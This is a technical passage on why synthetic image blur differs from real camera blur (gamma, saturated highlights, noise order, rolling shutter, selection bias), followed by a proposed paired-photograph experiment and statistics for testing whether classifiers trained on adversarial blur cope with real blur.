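Most synthetic blur mixes stored pixel values rather than light, the error in the order of steps mentioned at the start. *Towards Real-World Video Deblurring by Exploring Blur Formation Process* (2022) warns that the result may differ from real blur. A camera's conversion from light to stored values brightens dark tones and is roughly

stored value = light^(1/2.2),

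a step called gamma correction.

Suppose a blur mixes equal amounts of a bright pixel, stored as 0.8, and a dark one, stored as 0.2. Averaging the stored values gives 0.5, but a camera would average the light. The bright pixel represents 0.8^2.2 = 0.612 units of light and the dark one 0.2^2.2 = 0.029, so the mean is 0.321, which gamma correction turns into 0.321^(1/2.2), or about 0.60. The difference of 0.10 is about 25 of 255 brightness steps, far more than the usual limits on adversarial noise.

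The same thing happens to the eight-pixel edge used in earlier sections. Smearing the stored values over five pixels gives 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1. Smearing the light gives 0, 0, 0.48, 0.66, 0.79, 0.90, 1, 1, so the bright side seems to spread into the dark one. Converting the picture to light before blurring it, then converting it back, fixes this. According to *Assessing the Role of Datasets in the Generalization of Motion Deblurring Methods* (2022), the REDS dataset allows for gamma correction, the DVD dataset doesn't, and GoPro comes in both versions. The exponent 2.2 is an approximation. *Rethinking Blur Synthesis for Deep Real-World Image Deblurring* (2022) notes that a camera's true response is hard to estimate, and that blur made for one camera may not suit another.

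Very bright lights cause a different error. Imagine a lamp one pixel wide that is 20 times as bright as the brightest value the sensor can record. If the camera moves it across ten pixels, each receives twice the maximum and the photograph shows a solid white streak. But a sharp picture file stores the lamp as plain white, so spreading it over ten pixels gives each a tenth of white, leaving a faint trail. *Beyond Camera Motion Blur Removing* (2020) says that averaging video frames can't reproduce such highlights either, and adds artificial light sources to some pictures before blurring them.

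Synthetic blur also gets the order of blur and noise wrong. Blurring a finished picture averages away some of its grain, and a five-pixel kernel reduces independent noise by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. In a camera, much of the noise arises after the light has mixed, so a photograph can be both blurred and grainy. This is common in dim light, which requires long exposures and high sensitivity.

Rim, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied such differences in *Realistic Blur Synthesis for Learning Image Deblurring* by collecting real blurred photographs together with the matching sequences of sharp images. They used their analysis to develop a more realistic way of synthesizing blur, which improved deblurring on real photographs. They tested restoration, so their results don't show how much each difference matters to a classifier.

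Some differences between synthetic and real blur depend on the sensor or the scene. Many sensors read a picture row by row. If reading all the rows takes 20 milliseconds and each row's exposure lasts 10, the top row finishes its exposure before the bottom row starts. The two rows record different parts of the hand's movement, so simulating them takes different blur kernels. Blur made from one sharp picture also has the same problem as ABBA at the edges of moving objects.

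The choice of photographs also introduces a bias. People delete many of their failed shots, and Sayed and Brostow found very few blurry pictures in COCO, a large collection used to train detectors. The Flickr photographs are blurry ones that somebody chose to upload. Blind people can't easily check a photograph before sending it, so their pictures include failures that this selection leaves out. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) cites an analysis in which only 46% of 265 photographs that blind people took of medicine packages were legible. It also notes that researchers often exclude such low-quality pictures or treat them as edge cases.

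### A test with paired photographs

A direct test of real-blur transfer would need sharp and blurred photographs of the same scenes. It could work as follows:

1. Choose several hundred scenes, each with an object from the classifier's list of classes. Photograph each scene with two linked cameras, as in RealBlur, or take a sharp picture on a tripod and then hold the camera by hand. For focus errors, leave the camera on the tripod and change only the focus.
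2. Take ten blurred photographs of each scene and keep them all, including the failures. Save the unprocessed sensor data.
3. Place a small light next to the object, at the same distance from the camera. Its trace in the photograph shows the blur kernel. Measure the length of the trace, or the width of the disk for defocus, in pixels at the size the classifier receives. Crop the light out before testing.
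4. Blur each sharp picture with the measured kernel, working in light rather than stored values. This gives a synthetic copy of every real blurred photograph.
5. Train the same network on sharp pictures, with random blur and with adversarial blur, matching the severity of the two blurs as described earlier. Repeat each training run several times.
6. Test every network on the sharp, real blurred and synthetic blurred pictures.

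The difference in accuracy between the real photographs and their synthetic copies measures the effect of everything the simulation leaves out. People should also label the blurred photographs, so that testers can report the networks' accuracy separately for pictures that nobody could recognize.

Researchers should report accuracy separately for each range of blur lengths, for example up to 5 pixels, 6 to 10, and 11 to 20, because an overall average could hide that a network improved on heavy blur but got worse on slight blur. Each figure also needs a confidence interval. Networks tend to classify photographs of the same scene correctly or incorrectly together, so the intervals should come from resampling whole scenes rather than single photographs.

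Suppose we test two networks, one trained on adversarial blur and the other on random blur, on 400 photographs, each of a different scene and with a blur of 6 to 10 pixels. Only the first network is right on 36 photographs, and only the second is right on 20. The first network's accuracy is therefore higher by (36 − 20)/400, or 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 7.6. With 100 scenes and the same proportions, the interval would run from about −3 to 11, and we could not tell which network was better.

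If the real difference in average accuracy is as small as the 0.3 points in Wong and Kolter's experiment, detecting it would take about 60,000 scenes at this rate of disagreement. A more practical measure is the share of scenes that a network classifies correctly in all ten photographs. In the same experiment, the search made a larger difference to worst-case accuracy, between 3 and 12 points. If a difference of that size carries over to real blur, several hundred scenes could be enough to detect it.
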